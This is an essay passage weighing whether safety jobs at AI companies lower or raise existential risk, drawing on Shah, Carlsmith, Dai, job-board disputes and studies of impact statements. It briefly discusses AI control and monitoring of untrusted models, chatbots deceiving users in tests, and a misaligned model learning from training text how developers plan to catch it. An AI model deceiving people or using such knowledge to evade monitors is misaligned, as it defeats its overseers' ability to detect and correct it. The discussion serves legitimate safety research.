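Shah considers the first step plausible but doesn't expect it by default. Companies train models with rewards on tasks that last a week at most, so he expects a badly trained model to seek whatever reward it can get in that time. He thinks it is a further leap to expect long-term ambitions that would make the model seek power. He still considers the possibility serious enough to devote a career to.

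Shah thinks most of the difficulty comes in the third and fourth steps. Gemini has to meet so many competing requirements that DeepMind has room for only a few safety changes at a time. He therefore advises people to think of an AI company as "apathetic" rather than hostile. He doesn't mean this quite literally, because DeepMind has paid for an AGI safety team since well before he joined, though it didn't have to. But everyone is busy, so he advises anyone with a proposal to bring complete instructions and explain why it won't hurt what other teams care about.

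This affects whom he wants to hire. His team had less need than two years earlier for people who look for the ideal method and write a paper about it, and more need for people who "want to do the obvious thing and land it". As an invented example, suppose the team has 20 useful safeguards ready and can get four a year into Gemini. Hiring an engineer who raises that to five would add one more safeguard that year, whereas a researcher's idea for a twenty-first would add almost nothing.

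Company safety staff also help outside research have an effect. Shah says Redwood Research's work on AI control is probably the most useful external research for DeepMind. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood gave it a way to compare monitoring arrangements by safety and usefulness, and a distinction between models a developer can trust and models it can't. Shah expects to use arguments of this kind to show that Gemini is safe to run internally. Presumably Redwood's papers could influence Gemini only because someone at DeepMind understood them and was able to act on them.

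### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gives an unusually candid first-person explanation. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, writing mostly about risks from AI. He left to help Anthropic write the specification for its model Claude, a document that sets out what character Claude should have and how it should behave. His argument and his own doubts about it fit together roughly like this:

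| Step | His reservation |
|---|---|
| Companies are building AI that could destroy humanity's future | Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing this |
| A good specification will matter more as models become superhuman | Most of the danger may come from models that disobey their specification |
| His background suits him to improving it | He may find that it isn't a good fit |
| Anthropic does more good than harm, so helping it is fine | He is less sure of this than he would like to be |
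| This is the best thing he can do | He might do more valuable work elsewhere |

The second reservation most weakens the case for Carlsmith's particular job. It is easy to write "do not take over the world" in a specification, but much harder to build a model that obeys it. If, for illustration, 90% of the risk came from models disobeying their specifications, even a perfect specification could remove only the other 10%. Carlsmith gives this objection some weight but thinks the work is worth trying. He also expects to learn a lot from seeing how a company develops AI, after years of writing about it from a distance.

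On whether Anthropic does more good than harm, he argues that a leading company is well placed to study alarming behaviour in the most advanced models, publish its findings, set standards that others copy, and support regulation. When he imagines a world without Anthropic, he feels worse about it than about the present one, though he notes that the comparison also requires imagining what all its staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

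He doesn't think the answer settles whether to work there, because an individual can do good inside a harmful organisation. He concedes in a footnote that, by default, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so someone at a harmful one should expect to do harm unless their own work clearly has the opposite effect.

Carlsmith does not endorse building superintelligence, and writes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may do it anyway, and he supports efforts to prevent anyone from doing so until people understand far better how to do it safely. Some people who want such a halt think safety staff should work for it from outside the companies, because the companies have strong incentives to resist it. He replies that a halt only provides time, which somebody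 has to use to make AI safe, and that a company can help bring about a halt by sharing evidence of danger.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, focuses mostly on benefits outside the company. In his July 2025 interview, he said that a frontier company can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to adopt, try out policies that regulators could later make compulsory, and collect data on what advanced AI can do. None of these requires Anthropic to win a race, but each depends on a competitor or a government following its example.

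### Making AI easier to sell

One objection to all this is that making AI products safer also makes them better products. RLHF helps developers control their models, but it also made the models more useful, which has arguably sped up the whole field. Remmelt, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, expects other techniques for inspecting and aligning models to have the same effect, and adds that managers can order safety staff to do work they never agreed to do.

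80,000 Hours accepts that alignment research often speeds up AI, but guesses that much of it still lowers the risk on balance. It also points out that delaying AI research can backfire, because if the world's supply of computing power keeps growing during the delay, progress may be faster afterwards, leaving less time to study models that are nearly dangerous. Remmelt doubts that the supply would keep growing by itself, because the AI companies were the ones buying chips faster than Nvidia could make them.

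Safety staff also lend the company their reputation. Remmelt argues that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Carlsmith admits that joining Anthropic will signal more approval of the company than he feels. He wrote his essay partly to correct that impression, but far more people will hear that someone known for worrying about AI risk joined Anthropic than will read his long essay about his reservations.

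A common reply is that the company would otherwise hire somebody less able and less worried, who would be just as useful for publicity. One commenter on Remmelt's post recommends even jobs that make AI more capable. The commenter argues that an organisation's beliefs tend to converge over time, so it helps to have worried people in it, and that managers may find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than somebody whose whole job is safety.

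80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the person who accepts will probably do more harm than the runner-up would have. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, in which case an extra applicant increases the total amount of work done. And if someone claims to make no difference to the harm because others would do it anyway, the same reasoning applies to the good they expect to do.

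### Listing OpenAI's jobs

These arguments led to an open dispute over whether 80,000 Hours should list OpenAI jobs on its job board for people who want high-impact careers. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, July 2024) listed several reasons for distrusting the company. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to its team working on superintelligent systems, provided far less, and then disbanded the team. It had also used agreements that barred departing staff from criticising it or revealing that the agreements existed.

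Raemon left open the possibility that someone could do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need an explicit plan, the ability to work well with its leaders, and enough independence to keep their own judgement. Raemon also thought that a job board was the wrong way to find such people, and that OpenAI should have to earn back the trust it had lost.

In the discussion of Raemon's post, the job board's manager agreed that OpenAI had behaved badly but said that a listing wasn't an endorsement. The board had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The manager thought the security jobs were worth doing even at a reckless company, because it is better for the world if OpenAI's models don't leak. The manager also thought the safety jobs could still be important even if the people doing them had little political power. Each listing also linked to the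 nonprofit's article on the pros and cons. In an earlier dispute, Remmelt had complained that visitors could click straight through to an application without reading any such article.

Critics then asked how the board could tell a real safety job from a mislabelled one. One estimated a 55% chance that a job OpenAI called "safety" had much to do with existential risk, and a 25% chance that it would produce more safety than harm. Another person thought 55% was too low for jobs whose descriptions specified research on existential risk. This person cited recent OpenAI papers as genuine attempts at safety research, and said that people hired for such work mostly hadn't ended up doing something else against their will.

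Both sides could be right about the jobs and still disagree about the job board. An applicant can ask whether she has the skills Raemon describes, but the people who run the board have to consider everyone who might apply, including many who lack those skills.

80,000 Hours has since put more emphasis on what employees can do with their position. Its *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier companies that they have rare influence which may soon disappear. The examples from OpenAI include current employees whose objections to the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. The other examples are people who had left. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If these cases are typical, much of the value of working at a frontier company may come after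 leaving it.

### Problems that would hold up a release

Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety. Yet he felt bad when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, and he didn't know why until he woke up the next day. He published his explanation in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025).

Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they probably won't release an AI until it is solved. A problem is "illegible" if they overlook it or can't understand it, so they may release the AI anyway. Suppose a model has one problem of each kind. While the legible problem remains, the company waits, which gives other people time to work on the illegible one. If a safety team solves the legible problem, the company releases the model sooner with the illegible problem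 still in it, so the team's success may have raised the risk.

Wei Dai calls a safety problem "legible" when the leaders who decide whether to release an AI system recognise it. For most companies, his examples include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists some problems he considers harder to see, such as whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy and whether people neglect risks when they are trying to do good. He thinks making such a problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution before releasing the system. Work on a problem can also suddenly go from helpful to harmful, because once leaders recognise the problem, further work on a solution brings the release forward. He thinks people should then consider moving on to a more obscure problem.

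Many commenters doubted that leaders would wait for safety problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release models regardless of the state of their safety research, solving a legible problem doesn't speed up a release and is simply good. Dai replied that his argument then applies only to problems that would delay a release. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such problems exist. If the company's safety staff then fixed the problems that tests had found, they also helped to end the delay.

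Dai restates in his own terms a different reply, which Paul Christiano had made in earlier arguments about RLHF. On this view, researchers may have to solve a legible problem first to learn how to solve an illegible one. For example, they align today's models to prepare for aligning much more capable ones. Another commenter thought the best time to work on a problem may be just when it becomes legible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Dai's argument compares problems that are equally easy to make progress on, but in practice the illegible ones are often much harder.

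People also disagree about which problems are legible. Dai tends to treat mainstream technical safety work as legible and philosophical questions as neglected. A researcher testing for deception might answer that her problem is still illegible to most executives and politicians, so she is already doing what Dai recommends.

Dai's argument seems weakest when applied to Carlsmith's job at Anthropic, which prompted it. One commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because Claude's specification was poor. If so, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon without Carlsmith, but with a worse specification. Another commenter suggested that Carlsmith could use the job to explain obscure problems to his new colleagues, and Dai said he hoped Carlsmith would do more of that.

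### When the work turns into product safety

A researcher can also drift away from work on existential risk without changing her job title. Suppose she joins a company because she fears a superintelligent system that deceives its makers. She can't experiment on such a system, so she tests whether a current chatbot will deceive a user in an invented scenario. It does, and she trains it to stop. Her manager is pleased because customers don't want to be deceived. Some people call this the projection problem, in which researchers project a worry about future superintelligence onto today's models and end up doing ordinary quality control.

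A safety researcher's work at a frontier AI company can fail to reduce risk in two ways. She may misread her results, because a chatbot that deceives someone in an artificial test may only be working through a badly constrained task, with no aims of its own. She may also be doing work the company would have paid for anyway, in which case she does little to reduce existential risk, even if the work is good. Similarly, engineers who make self-driving cars safer do useful work, but they also help put more of those cars on the road.

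Shah thinks researchers can make progress by studying what goes wrong with current models, forecasting what might go wrong over roughly the next year, and fixing it by fairly normal methods. A monitoring system built for today's Gemini could still be in place when a more dangerous version arrives. But he doesn't think the success of alignment methods on current systems is strong evidence about superhuman ones, so someone who shares his optimism still has to explain why a particular fix will work on those systems too.

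The researcher could check her project by asking whether a company that cared only about sales would do it. Such a company would clearly teach its chatbot not to insult customers, so people worried about extinction don't need to work on that. Monitoring a model's actions inside the company is less obviously profitable, at least before a serious failure.

### One point of safety, h points of haste

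All four objections allow that the work reduces some danger, and then claim that it adds more. Suppose a safety project would cut existential risk by one percentage point if nothing else changed. But it also brings deployment forward, and the lost time for preparation adds h points. Then:

Net change in risk = h − 1

The project helps if h is below 1 and does harm if it is above 1. One estimate of h is the number of months the project brings deployment forward, times the risk each lost month adds. If each month adds a quarter of a point, the project breaks even at four months. Someone who thinks companies will deploy regardless puts the number of months close to zero, while Dai would put it higher for a legible problem.

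Nobody can measure either number. The table shows the chance that the project does harm for several best guesses about h and two levels of uncertainty, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Best guess for h | Typically off by a factor of 3 | Typically off by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 46% | 48% |

Someone whose best guess is that the benefit is twice the harm, but who admits to being typically off by a factor of 10, should still see a 38% chance of doing more harm than good. An honest estimate of that chance will be near 50% if the two effects look similar in size, or if the person hardly knows how large one of them is.

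Whether to go ahead also depends on how large the harm or benefit could be, not just on the chance of harm. If the best guess for h is 0.6 and it is typically off by a factor of 3, the project has a 68% chance of helping. But it can cut the risk by at most one point, and in a bad case it could add five. The average value of h is about 1.1, so the project raises the risk slightly on average, even though it will probably help. A safety employee could narrow the range of h somewhat by finding out which unsolved problems her company's executives would actually wait to see solved.

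### If nobody knows the sign

Doubts about whether the work reduces risk or increases it extend well beyond company jobs. The 49% chance of making things worse attributed to Karnofsky is other people's paraphrase of his view, and should not be treated as a calculated figure like the one above. It is also separate from his odds on the future. He thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as it could, but still puts roughly even odds on things going well. Someone could be confident about the future and unsure whether their own work helps, or the reverse. If this kind of doubt is why Jesse Clifton gave up running the Center on Long-Term Risk, he responded more drastically than Karnofsky, who has kept working.

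Safety advice has reversed before. Shah told Wiblin that two or three years earlier, people had wanted to include alignment research in AI models' training data so that the models would get better at helping with it. Opinion is now almost the opposite, because people worry that a model could learn from such text to act like a malicious AI, or that a misaligned model could learn how its developers plan to catch it.

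Dai was startled that nobody seemed to have written down his argument in decades of discussion about AI risk. Some readers replied that they had found it obvious, and one thought a 2023 talk contained the core of it. Dai asked what other considerations the field was still missing. A commenter answered that anyone who takes those missing considerations seriously should conclude that they are clueless about how to reduce AI risk.

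The philosophical argument behind that conclusion is that a project affects the risk in many ways, and its staff have thought of only a few. They can't estimate how large the other effects are or whether they raise or lower the risk, and they have no particular reason to assume that these effects cancel out. So they shouldn't give a single number for the project's overall effect, and can defend at most a range, such as anything from 2 points worse to 3 points better. If the range for every option includes both harm and benefit, they have no grounds for calling any option better than doing nothing.

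This is worse than being 50% sure. Someone who thinks a project is exactly as good as doing nothing should start it if it becomes slightly better. But if someone thinks the project could be anywhere from 2 points worse than doing nothing to 3 points better, improving it by a tenth of a point only shifts that range to between 1.9 points worse and 3.1 points better, and they still don't know whether to start.

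Some people reply that unknown effects can be ignored because they are as likely to be good as bad. That reasoning works for a coin toss, but not knowing which way the effects lean isn't evidence that they balance out. When people in AI safety have discovered effects of their work late, they have often found that the work speeds up AI by making it more useful.

A practical reply is that doing nothing has unknown effects too. A researcher who leaves Anthropic still has to spend her time on something, so the argument also applies to an ordinary life. She is therefore free to act on the effects she does understand, though this reply doesn't show that she is right to do so.

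Dai accepts much of the argument and thinks it favours stopping AI development over building superintelligence, because stopping changes the world less radically and its results should be easier to foresee. A halt could also give people time to look for considerations they have missed. But it could have surprising effects too. 80,000 Hours worries that progress could be faster afterwards, and Carlsmith worries that enforcing a halt might lead to extreme concentrations of power.

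### What would make them leave

People who are unsure whether their work reduces AI risk or increases it can still say what would change their minds. Carlsmith plans to leave Anthropic if it keeps him from writing publicly as much as he wants to. He needs the company's approval only to write about his work there, and can otherwise publish freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He would also leave if he concluded that the job was a mistake, though he thinks he is most likely to leave for a better opportunity elsewhere.

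It is unclear whether Carlsmith would notice if his shares in Anthropic influenced his judgment. In the comments on his essay, a reader asked why someone judging Claude's specification should accept shares that would lose value if he found further training unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that they had hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing for something costly, and that social pressures were a much stronger source of bias. A sceptic answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He has decided to take the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and his family, and to keep the decision under review.

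A participant in the job board dispute described a friend who had thought hard about joining OpenAI and concluded the alignment work there was good. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. One anecdote proves little, but it suggests that staff should discuss their reasons with people outside the company while they still work there.

Karnofsky thinks that when a company should stop depends on more than how capable its AI is. Speaking only for himself, he said he would want no further part in development if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask "what can you accomplish by pausing?" A pause might lead governments to regulate and other companies to stop, or they might laugh and carry on. This test is sensible, but an employee could always answer that it isn't the right time to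 pause yet.

Raemon reports that several of the safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024 said they left because they had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Their concern was the company's conduct, so no result from their own research could have resolved it.

Several employees who have stayed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Carlsmith hadn't signed when a reader asked him about it, because he wanted to think through how much public support an otherwise safe technology should need. But he supports the right kind of global ban. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

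## Forms and trials that test whether writing it down helps

Asking safety workers to write down how their work lowers risk is worthwhile only if they make better decisions afterwards, such as dropping a useless project. No one seems to have run a trial of this in AI safety. The closest evidence comes from forms that AI researchers fill in about their papers, and from experiments on start-up founders and people explaining everyday objects.

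### Fifteen questions about existential risk

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes an x-risk (existential risk) sheet, a questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own safety papers. Seven of its 15 questions need a written answer and the other eight are tick boxes.

The sheet begins with the work's long-term effect on advanced AI. Under "direct effects", researchers name the dangers their work addresses, such as AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Under "diffuse effects", they name conditions that make accidents less likely in general, such as an organisation's attitude to safety or the cost of adding a safety feature. They also describe a future in which the research could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They then tick boxes for reasons the work might have no effect. One reason is that the method makes AI less useful, so companies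 under competitive pressure would avoid it.

The rest of the sheet mostly covers side effects on general capabilities, meaning how good AI is at tasks of all kinds. Researchers explain why their work improves safety more than capabilities, and name one way it could speed up AI or bring on existential risk sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika want them to measure the effect on capabilities where they can. For example, someone who invents a better way for an image classifier to detect unusual inputs should also check the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. If detection and accuracy both improve, the model may simply have become more capable, and it is unclear whether anyone is safer.

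This covers the threat model and possible harm quite well, but Hendrycks and Mazeika don't directly ask who will use the method or what else the researcher could do with the time.

### A completed sheet

One of their examples concerns a well-known paper on adversarial training. An attacker can often fool an image classifier by changing an image very slightly. In adversarial training, developers train the classifier on the worst changes an attacker could make within a fixed distance of the original image. The argument on the sheet runs roughly as follows:

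1. People give an advanced AI a measurable stand-in for what they want, called a proxy.
2. The AI looks for behaviour that scores well on the proxy, and finds its flaws much as an attacker would.
3. Adversarial training produces a proxy with fewer flaws to exploit.
4. The AI therefore does less damage.

The third step is the weakest. If someone slightly alters the pixels in a picture of a cat, it is still a picture of a cat, so the developers know the correct label. But changing one small action in a safe plan for running a power station might make the plan deadly. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the distance measures used for images may be irrelevant to proxies. They say the method could carry over "given a suitable distance metric", but finding that metric could be most of the problem.

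Adoption is also doubtful. Adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images and considerably more expensive to train. On the sheet, these drawbacks count as evidence that the work doesn't speed up AI, but they are also why Hendrycks and Mazeika tick the box about competitive pressure. They acknowledge that most image classifiers in use are trained without adversarial training, and hope that further research will reduce the drawbacks. It would help a researcher with this problem to name someone who might accept the drawbacks for the extra safety, such as a maker of self-driving cars.

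The example sheets all describe papers that had already been published, so they came too late to affect the research. Hendrycks and Mazeika had co-written at least two of these papers, one of which introduced text games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run their experiments faster, the researchers had modified a software library to generate text more efficiently, which they admit "contributes to general capabilities research". They still left the relevant box unticked because they reasoned that the change was minor and other tools offered similar gains. They may well be right, but people defending a finished paper have an obvious reason to see its side effects as minor.

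It is unclear how many other researchers have used the sheet since 2022. It hasn't become a standard requirement at the big machine learning conferences.

### Work that doesn't fit a chain

Hendrycks and Mazeika don't think every researcher should have to show a direct link between their work and a catastrophe. They argue that accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause, so tracing an accident back to one cause leaves out much of what matters.

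Suppose a chemical plant leaks after a valve fails. The managers may also have cut inspections to save money, and the operators may have stopped reacting to alarms because so many were false. An engineer who makes the alarms more reliable helps prevent leaks, even though she can't say which leak she prevented or what would have started it. If she had to write a five-step chain from better alarms to one particular disaster, she would probably make her work look less useful than it is.

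This is a good objection to insisting on a single chain, but she should still be able to say which condition she expects to improve and how anyone would notice. "Fewer operators will ignore real alarms" is specific enough to check, but "safety culture", which appears on the adversarial training sheet, is too vague. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that the paper helped build the field by creating a metric, and other researchers took up the method as a common baseline. It is much harder to tell whether this made any AI company more careful.

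### Whole research directions and single lines

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) applies similar questions to whole areas of research. It discusses 29 research directions, such as making AI systems easier to understand and predicting how people with limited reasoning abilities will behave. For each, it describes a scenario that motivates the research, earlier work to build on, and possible harmful side effects. Critch and Krueger included directions that could do harm because leaving them out would have produced "a very empty document".

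A researcher can read this before she chooses a project, when it could still change her mind. Critch and Krueger consider risks from social conditions, such as companies racing each other or people losing their economic role, as well as from a single AI system going wrong. But they don't rank the 29 directions or estimate how likely the scenarios are, and they call their method "highly rudimentary". If a direction could help in one scenario and do harm in another, the researcher still has to work out which scenario is more likely and how her own project would make a difference.

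At the other extreme, the 2025 *Shallow Review of technical AI safety*, a survey of research agendas, gives theories of impact of about one line each. That helps readers compare dozens of agendas. An invented example would be "monitoring catches dangerous behaviour before it does damage". A newcomer could learn from that line what monitoring research is for, but not who would install the monitor or what they would do when it went off. The line is also easy to copy into a grant application, where it could pass for the applicant's own reasoning.

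### What happened when a conference required it

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring every paper to include a discussion of its possible effects on society, good and bad. The requirement applied to nearly 1,900 accepted papers.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all the statements, which averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, and the shortest statements said only "Not applicable". In theoretical subjects, where the conference had explicitly allowed opting out, a quarter did so. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, some of whose authors worked mainly on analysing such issues. Statements contained an average of 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. This is a crude measure, since it misses benefits stated in neutral words, such as that hospitals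 could use the method.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines 300 of the statements. Some authors were quite specific, such as a group that worked through what its method would mean for parole decisions. Others mentioned only benefits, or added one short warning at the end. Some wrote that the work had no foreseeable consequences for society, in the words the conference had suggested. The paper also cites a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. The respondents saw the statement as a burden, and most spent less than two hours on it.

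The conference also sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise their statements or remove problematic data. Removing data changes the research itself, but the authors did it because acceptance depended on it. It was also rare, since the conference received more than 9,400 submissions.

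The requirement lasted one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more freedom in how they discussed it. The organisers replaced the statement with a checklist that also covered matters such as reproducibility. One question was whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, and they could answer "no" without automatic rejection. The organisers put the checklist in the standard template so that authors would see it while writing, and wanted it to burden them as little as possible.

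Most authors then stopped discussing the subject. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for key phrases and found a discussion of social impact in only 32.9%. They read 231 of these discussions closely. Authors attributed possible harm to malicious users in 14% of them and suggested a way to reduce the harm in 11%. Only five of the papers had put such a measure into practice.

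NeurIPS still uses a checklist, but authors can complete it and miss a harm that matters to people worried about AI risk. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers that the question about social impact doesn't apply. It mentions one benefit, a cheaper way to diagnose training set-ups as computing budgets grow, but no harms, on the grounds that its method helps people understand neural networks. Someone who fears rapid AI progress might count cheaper diagnosis of large training runs as a harm. The x-risk sheet would have prompted the authors to consider this. The examples in the NeurIPS guidelines, which *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces, cover topics such as disinformation, surveillance and privacy.

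AI safety workers might take such a form more seriously, because many of them chose their work for its effect on the world. Most NeurIPS authors presumably didn't, and they had to add a paragraph to finished research. Ashurst and colleagues blame the weak statements partly on incentives, because authors gained little by thinking hard about harm. But a safety researcher applying for a grant has an even stronger reason to play up the benefits, because the funder is paying for them.

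These studies measure what authors wrote, and none shows whether the authors chose their next project differently. In the survey of 50 researchers, some supporters of the requirement said the most valuable part was thinking about the question, which might not show in the text.

### Founders who learned to test their ideas

Trials with start-up founders come closer to measuring decisions. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making*, randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups. Both groups attended ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. One group also learned to state a theory of why the business would succeed, draw predictions from it and test them rigorously. The other group followed its intuitions. The researchers collected data 16 times over about a year.

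Suppose a founder wants to deliver breakfast to offices. Her theory is that office workers skip breakfast because the queues at cafés are too long. If so, workers near crowded cafés should order more often than workers near quiet ones, and she can check this with a few dozen trial orders before she pays for an app. If the two groups order equally often, her theory is probably wrong, even if the total number of orders looks encouraging.

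The founders who learned the scientific approach were more likely to abandon their projects. They were also more likely to make a "radical pivot", changing the type of customer or what the business offers them. Their revenues also increased.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined this trial with three more, in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. The training increased the number of abandoned ideas in all three new trials. It also made founders more likely to pivot once or twice, and less likely to pivot more than twice or not at all. The researchers again report better business performance.

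The finding about abandoned ideas is the most convincing, because it held up in new places and with different kinds of firms. The finding about pivots has been less stable. The 2020 trial found more pivots among the trained founders. An earlier version of the larger study, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making: Large Scale Replication and Extension*, also covered 759 firms but reported fewer pivots and linked this to higher performance. The published version reported one or two pivots. In each case the researchers could explain why their result was a sign of good judgement. They say openly that they developed their theory from the results, which is legitimate. But by the standard they teach founders, somebody should now use it to predict what will happen in a new group of firms.

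No independent researchers seem to have repeated the work yet. FORRT's public database of replications lists the 2024 study as a successful replication of *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, but three of the 2024 authors had also run the original trial, and the 759 firms include the original ones. FORRT has no replication of the 2024 study itself on record, and warns that this isn't evidence of failure.

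### Dropping more projects

Camuffo and colleagues regard abandoning an idea as a good outcome because it frees a founder to work on something better. That depends on which ideas people abandon. Suppose a field has 100 projects, 20 of which are useful, and writing out a theory of impact affects them like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Abandoned without the exercise | Abandoned with it | Extra projects abandoned |
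|---|---|---|---|
| 80 useless projects | 20% | 50% | 24 |
| 20 useful projects | 5% | 15% | 2 |

The field frees 24 teams from useless work and loses two useful projects. This is a good trade unless a useful project is worth more than 12 times what a freed team would achieve instead. If the exercise makes people more doubtful in general and raises both rates by 10 percentage points, the field frees only eight teams and still loses two useful projects, so the break-even point falls from 12 to four. If a few projects do most of the good in AI safety, a useful project might be worth more than four times what a freed team would achieve.

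Founders are probably better than safety workers at telling good ideas from bad ones, because founders can learn from sales. But safety workers can test some of the earlier steps in a theory of impact. Before the monitoring researcher builds anything, she could show a rough design to engineers at three AI companies and predict that at least one will offer to try it. If none does, she has evidence after only a few meetings that companies may not adopt it.

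But if she tests only the steps that are easy to test, she may end up with a monitor that companies love but that doesn't catch dangerous systems. She can partly guard against this by asking a colleague to build a model that misbehaves in ways she hasn't seen, then checking whether her monitor catches it. Even then, she won't know whether the monitor would work on a much more capable system.

The trials also tested a course, which is a much bigger intervention than a form. Teachers taught founders to run tests as well as state theories, and the founders practised repeatedly, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from stating the theory. A safety organisation that gives its staff a one-page template shouldn't expect the same results.

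### Explaining how a zip works

Research in psychology gives one reason to think that writing alone could help. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then tried to write out, step by step, how some of these things work, and rated their understanding lower afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

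Something similar could easily happen with a theory of impact. A governance researcher may feel she knows how her report will influence a law until she spends ten minutes trying to write down who will read it, when, and what they will do next. If she gets stuck after "policymakers will be better informed", she has found the part she needs to work on.

But a person who can't explain how a zip works can find the missing step by looking at one, while nobody can look at a future AI catastrophe to check whether a monitor would have prevented it. Gaps in an explanation of AI risk are also easier to fill with something plausible. A fluent writer could produce a page of steps without noticing that she doesn't know how any of them would happen, and she might even finish more confident than she began.

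Lower confidence might help a researcher who has never questioned her plan, but not everyone needs it. Ada, the data scientist who couldn't form an opinion on AI risk, already knew how much she didn't understand. And a person who admits to understanding her project less well than she thought may still carry on with it, so the fall in ratings is weak evidence that she would make a better decision.

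### Writing it before the decision

People who have already spent a year on a project, or have just accepted a job, tend to look for reasons why it was a good idea when they explain it. A compulsory form can make this worse, because it requires a justification even from people who don't have one. The completed x-risk sheets and the NeurIPS statements are both open to this problem. The founders were in a better position because they learned to make predictions while they could still change or abandon their ideas.

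She could reduce the problem by writing the explanation before she commits to the project and including a result that would make her stop. For the monitoring researcher, this might be that no company has agreed to test her design within six months. She should date the page and give it to a colleague, because otherwise she could easily decide later that a polite email from one company counts as agreement. It would also help if someone who doubts the project wrote the part about possible harm.

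A training provider such as BlueDot could test whether this works. BlueDot could randomly assign half of the people doing its *Personal Theory of Impact* exercise to write their brief before choosing a project, and the other half to write it afterwards. Six months later, it would count how many people in each group had dropped or substantially changed their plans. If the true rates were 20% and 10%, BlueDot would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

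The count wouldn't show whether the changes were improvements. To test that, outside reviewers could compare each person's old and new plans, without knowing which is which, and say which they would rather fund. Ideally, the reviewers would include people who disagree about where the risk comes from. If even they tended to prefer the new plans, that would be better evidence that writing things down helps than anything the field has now.
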